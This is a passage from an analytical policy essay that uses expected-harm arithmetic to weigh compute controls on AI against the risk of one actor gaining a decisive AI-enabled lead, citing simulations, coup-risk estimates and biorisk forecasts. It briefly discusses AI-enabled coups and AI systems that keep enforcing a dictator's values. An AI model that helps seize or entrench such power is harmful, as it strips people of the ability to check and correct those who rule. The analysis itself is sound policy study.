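| Case | q₀ | q₁ | Expected harm that gates avert | Gates win if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress, and gates restrain the leader | 20% | 12% | 8 | about 27% |
| Slow AI progress | 3% | 2% | 1 | about 3% |
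| Gates strengthen a front-runner that also controls them | 20% | 25% | −5 | no value |

With fast progress, gates are worth having even if they have a 25% chance of being abused. With slow progress, the danger is small and gates avert a third of it, so a 4% chance of abuse is enough to outweigh the benefit. If gates help the front-runner, they do more harm than good even if officials never abuse them.

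All the probabilities have to cover the same period. This matters most for g, because each year that gates exist gives someone another chance to capture them. If the chance of capture is 2% a year, g reaches 3% in less than two years and 27% after about 15. A government that expects one dangerous period, followed by a safer one, could therefore justify gates that expire but not permanent ones.

### Evidence for q₀ and q₁

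*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) comes closest to estimating how many decisive leads gates could prevent. It simulates two competing economies in which better AI leads to wider use, and the experience and income from that use allow better AI and more hardware. In about half of 4,000 runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so it is not a probability. About five-eighths of the runs assumed that a technological lead helps the leader extend it, as in an intelligence explosion, and these runs produced 96% of the extreme outcomes.

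Sytsma then took the runs with extreme outcomes and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response combined tight controls on advanced compute with limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. With an intelligence explosion, this response averted the extreme outcome in only 3–12% of runs, depending on how forceful it was. A forceful response that came earlier averted it in about 25%. Without an explosion, even the late response averted it in 30–93% of runs, although there were only 82 such runs.

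These percentages can replace the assumed effect of gates in the first two cases, keeping q₀ at 20% for fast progress and 3% for slow:

| Progress | Response | Share of decisive leads averted | Gates win if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Late and weak | 3% | 2% |
| Fast | Late and strong | 12% | 8% |
| Fast | Early and strong | 25% | 17% |
| Slow | Late and weak | 30% | 3% |
| Slow | Late and strong | 93% | 9% |

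The first case assumed that gates avert 40% of decisive leads, a larger share than in any of the fast rows. If Sytsma's model is roughly right, gates that arrive late are worth no more in a fast world than in a slow one, because the danger is greater but they avert a smaller share of it. In a fast world, starting early doubles the amount of abuse at which strong gates are still worth having.

In the simulation the follower restricts the leader, whereas American chip controls restrict the followers. The percentages therefore apply only to gates that somebody can and will close against the leader. The model also leaves out alliances and institutional responses, and it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

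The value of q₀ depends on what "decisive" means. Luisa Rodriguez summarises a podcast discussion whose guests doubt that AI could make trying to dominate a nuclear-armed state a sensible gamble. An attacker can't test a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target, so it can't be nearly certain of success. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of 200 warheads would leave ten. If a decisive lead must include power over nuclear-armed states, q₀ should be much lower than if it only requires control of a single country.

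Tom Davidson guessed in *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over 30 years was about 10%, compared with about 2% from political trends ignoring AI. His guess can't be used as q₀, because a coup can succeed without a decisive lead over the rest of the world. It also doesn't distinguish between a future with compute controls and one without them.

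Other safeguards change q₀ too. Forethought thinks its suggested limits on a leading laboratory, such as outside oversight, could make the risk of a decisive lead very low if governments implemented them well. If such measures cut q₀ from 20% to 5% and gates still averted 40% of the remaining risk, the ceiling for g would fall from 27% to about 7%, so the case for gates is strongest for people who expect every other safeguard to fail.

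### When the gatekeeper is also the leader

Controls can move power from one actor to another. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. q₀ and q₁ therefore have to include every actor that could gain a decisive lead, not just the laboratories that the gates target.

Suppose that gates make a private laboratory much less likely to win but help the government that directs them:

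| Who gains the decisive lead | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| A private laboratory | 15% | 5% |
| The government that directs the gates | 5% | 12% |
| Anyone | 20% | 17% |

If we count only laboratories, gates reduce risk by ten percentage points and are the better option if g is below 33%. Including the government lowers the reduction to three points and the threshold for g to 10%.

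The opposite mistake is to count the government's victory twice. If officials use the gates to gain a decisive lead, that outcome is already part of q₁, and L already covers all the harm in it. Adding the same 12% to g counts that harm again, which makes expected harm with gates appear to be 17 + 0.12 × 30 = 20.6, slightly more than the 20 without them. The correct figure is 17 if officials commit no other abuse, so the double counting wrongly makes the gates look like the worse option.

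To avoid this, let c be the chance that someone abuses the gates and that somebody also gains a decisive lead. The rule becomes

(q₀ − q₁)·L > (g − c)·h.

Each possible future counts once, under the worst thing that happens in it. In the three cases above, g already means abuse that stops short of a decisive lead, such as officials selling licences or cutting off a political opponent's company.

### How irreversibility changes L and h

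The total harm from concentrated power depends on how much harm it does each year and how long it lasts. If there is a constant chance each year that others end it, its average duration in years is 1 divided by that chance. Suppose a decisive lead does 5 units of harm a year and has a 5% chance of ending each year. It lasts 20 years on average, so L = 100. If abuse of the gates does 6 units of harm a year but has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts 5 years on average, so h = 30. In this example, abuse of the gates is worse per year, but a decisive lead does more harm overall because it lasts longer.

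Applied to the first case, with q₀ at 20% and q₁ at 12%, different durations give these results:

| Yearly chance that a decisive lead ends | Yearly chance that gate abuse ends | L | h | Gates win if g is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 30 | 27% |
| 1% | 20% | 500 | 30 | any value |
| 5% | 4% | 100 | 150 | 5% |
| 1% | 4% | 500 | 150 | 27% |

The case for gates gets stronger if only the decisive lead becomes harder to undo, and nearly disappears if only the abuse of gates does. Making both five times as durable leaves the case unchanged.

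There are good reasons to expect a decisive lead to last. Workers and soldiers would have lost their leverage. 80,000 Hours points out that even a dictator's death might not end the regime, because AI systems could keep enforcing the dictator's values. If one state dominated the world, no outside power would be left to threaten it. Elections may also come too late, because Davidson expects that AI-enabled coups will become possible, and that whether they happen will be settled, within a single four-year period.

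Gates are easier to undo as long as they are ordinary regulations that a later government can repeal. Locks built into hardware would remain while the chips were in use, and officials who have abused a power are unlikely to give it up willingly.

If repeal is realistic, that is another reason to adopt gates early. A government can remove them if AI progress turns out to be slow, but it can't restrain a leader who has already become powerful enough to ignore it. This argument fails if the gates themselves would give someone lasting control.

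Some people consider permanent domination so bad that no finite L could represent it. Because a gatekeeper could also become permanently dominant, the only useful comparison left in that case is between the chances of permanent domination by anyone with and without gates. If gatekeepers posed no such risk, any reduction in q would seem to justify any amount of ordinary abuse.

### Who holds the power

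So far L has been the same for every holder, which keeps the comparison about concentration. Most people also care who the holder is. Davidson says ten people in control would be better than one because they would represent more moral views, they would have to deliberate, and the selection for psychopaths would be a little weaker. He also wants whoever holds power to be competent and open to many views of how society should work. 80,000 Hours warns that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that good intentions may not last once nobody can remove the ruler.

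A reader can include such judgements by giving each holder a separate L. In the example with a laboratory and a government, the harm from a dominant laboratory can stay at 100. A reader who thinks a dominant government would do half as much harm gets an expected harm, before counting other abuse, of 17.5 without gates and 11 with them. A reader who thinks it would do twice as much harm gets 25 without gates and 29 with them. The first reader should therefore support gates and the second should oppose them, even though both use the same probabilities.

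That is why the judgement about the holder's identity should come second and be stated openly. Two people who disagree even when they use the same L for every holder disagree about how gates work. If they disagree only after giving different holders different values of L, the dispute is about whom to trust, and further research on chips will not settle it.

The kind of power that gates confer also affects h. Davidson distinguishes between setting limits on AI systems and steering them. A law that forbids everyone to use AI for a coup doesn't help anyone carry one out, but making the systems loyal to the head of state does. Similarly, an official who can only refuse chips above a published threshold has less power to abuse than one who can demand access to a company's models in return for a licence.

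### Adding open models and misuse

Wide diffusion of open-weight models is another alternative to gates. It might reduce the chance of a decisive lead without creating a gatekeeper, but it would also let dangerous people use the models. Misuse is not a form of concentrated power, so it needs its own term. Let q₂ be the chance of a decisive lead with open models and m the extra expected harm from misuse. Gates are better than diffusion when

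(q₂ − q₁)·L + m > g·h.

The best available numbers for m concern biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

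The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports forecasts for a future in which AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The median specialist put the yearly risk in that future at 1.25%, and at 0.4% with three safeguards: a ban on open weights for frontier models, protection against users who try to trick a model into helping, and mandatory screening by companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA.

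Over ten years, 1.25% a year adds up to a 12% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 0.4% a year to about 4%. If an epidemic does 10 units of harm, on the scale where a decisive lead does 100, the difference gives m = 0.8. If it is as bad as a decisive lead, m = 8. With q₁ at 12% and h at 30, the results are:

| Chance of a decisive lead with open models | m = 0 | m = 0.8 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
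| 16% | g below 13% | g below 16% | g below 40% |
| 10% | gates never win | gates never win | g below 20% |

If open models would prevent a decisive lead better than gates would, the case for gates depends on openness adding a lot of harm from misuse. Both values of m probably overstate that harm, because part of the reduction comes from screening DNA orders, which would also help if models were open. The Belfer Center notes that American rules on screening don't bind all private suppliers. Extending the rules to all of them would lower m without restricting any model.

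Forecasters can also be wrong about how quickly the danger arrives. Most of the specialists expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found much of the research speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is now old, but the paper's criticism of the research still applies, because the newer numbers are expert judgements too. Any benefit that open models bring to defenders should also be subtracted from the figure.

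Finally, m belongs in the comparison only if gates keep dangerous models closed. If gates limit compute but the same models circulate anyway, misuse is equally likely with or without them, and m is zero.

### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has observed a decisive lead in AI, so there is no data from which to calculate how often one occurs. A critic can fairly say that multiplying one guess by another only makes opinion look like measurement. Forethought admits that its view of a merged Western project depends on weighing the risk of domination against the risks of AI takeover and dangerous proliferation, and that it has not modelled this trade-off.

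Using ranges, as Sytsma's simulations do, removes some of the false precision. For example, if gates reduce the chance of a decisive lead by 2 to 15 percentage points and L is 2 to 10 times h, the ceiling for g runs from 4% to 150%. Someone who puts g below 4% can support gates across that whole range, but someone with a higher estimate has to narrow the range before reaching a verdict, and the rule doesn't provide a way to do that.

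The rule shows what each side has to believe. With L at 100 and h at 30, a supporter who thinks the gates have a 50% chance of being captured must also think they cut the chance of a decisive lead by more than 15 percentage points. An opponent who accepts that the gates would cut it by 8 points must think that g, the chance of capture, is above 27%, or that abuse of the gates does more harm than assumed here.

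In the third case, where gates make a decisive lead more likely, they are the worse option for all positive L and h, whatever the value of g. Finding out whether q₁ is higher or lower than q₀ is therefore more useful than refining g. This is partly a factual question about whom the controls slow down.

Estimating q₀ and q₁ separately is risky because the conclusion depends on their difference. If both estimates are off by 5 points in opposite directions, an 8-point benefit can become a 2-point loss. It is safer to ask directly what share of decisive leads the gates would prevent, and by what mechanism.

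The errors may also be linked. Forethought observes that a good version of either one project or several depends heavily on the US government doing a good job. Gates depend on this too, because a careless or corrupt government would make abuse more likely and would also be worse at restraining the leader, raising g and q₁ together. Forethought considers the difference between good and bad versions more important than the number of projects. Similarly, in the illustrative cases, the same q₀ of 20% leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether gates restrain the leader or help it.

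### Fast or slow progress, independent or dependent gatekeepers

Which option is better depends mainly on how fast AI improves and whether the gatekeepers can act against the leader. "Dependent" below means that one government directs the gatekeepers and favours its own front-runner. The table uses L = 100 and h = 30, and its percentages are illustrative.

| Progress | Gatekeepers | q₀ and q₁ | Verdict | Inputs that would change it |
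|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Independent | 20% and 12% | Gates are less concentrating if g is below 27% | A higher q₁, because gates start late or the leader already has enough chips; a higher h, because nobody can repeal them |
| Fast | Dependent | 20% and 25% | Gates are more concentrating whatever g is | A q₁ below 20%, which would require the government to restrain its own front-runner |
| Slow | Independent | 3% and 2% | Gates are more concentrating unless g is below 3% | A higher q₀, because research automation speeds up; a lower g, because the gates are narrow and expire soon |
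| Slow | Dependent | 3% and 3% | Gates are more concentrating if there is any chance of abuse | A q₁ below 3%, together with a very low g |
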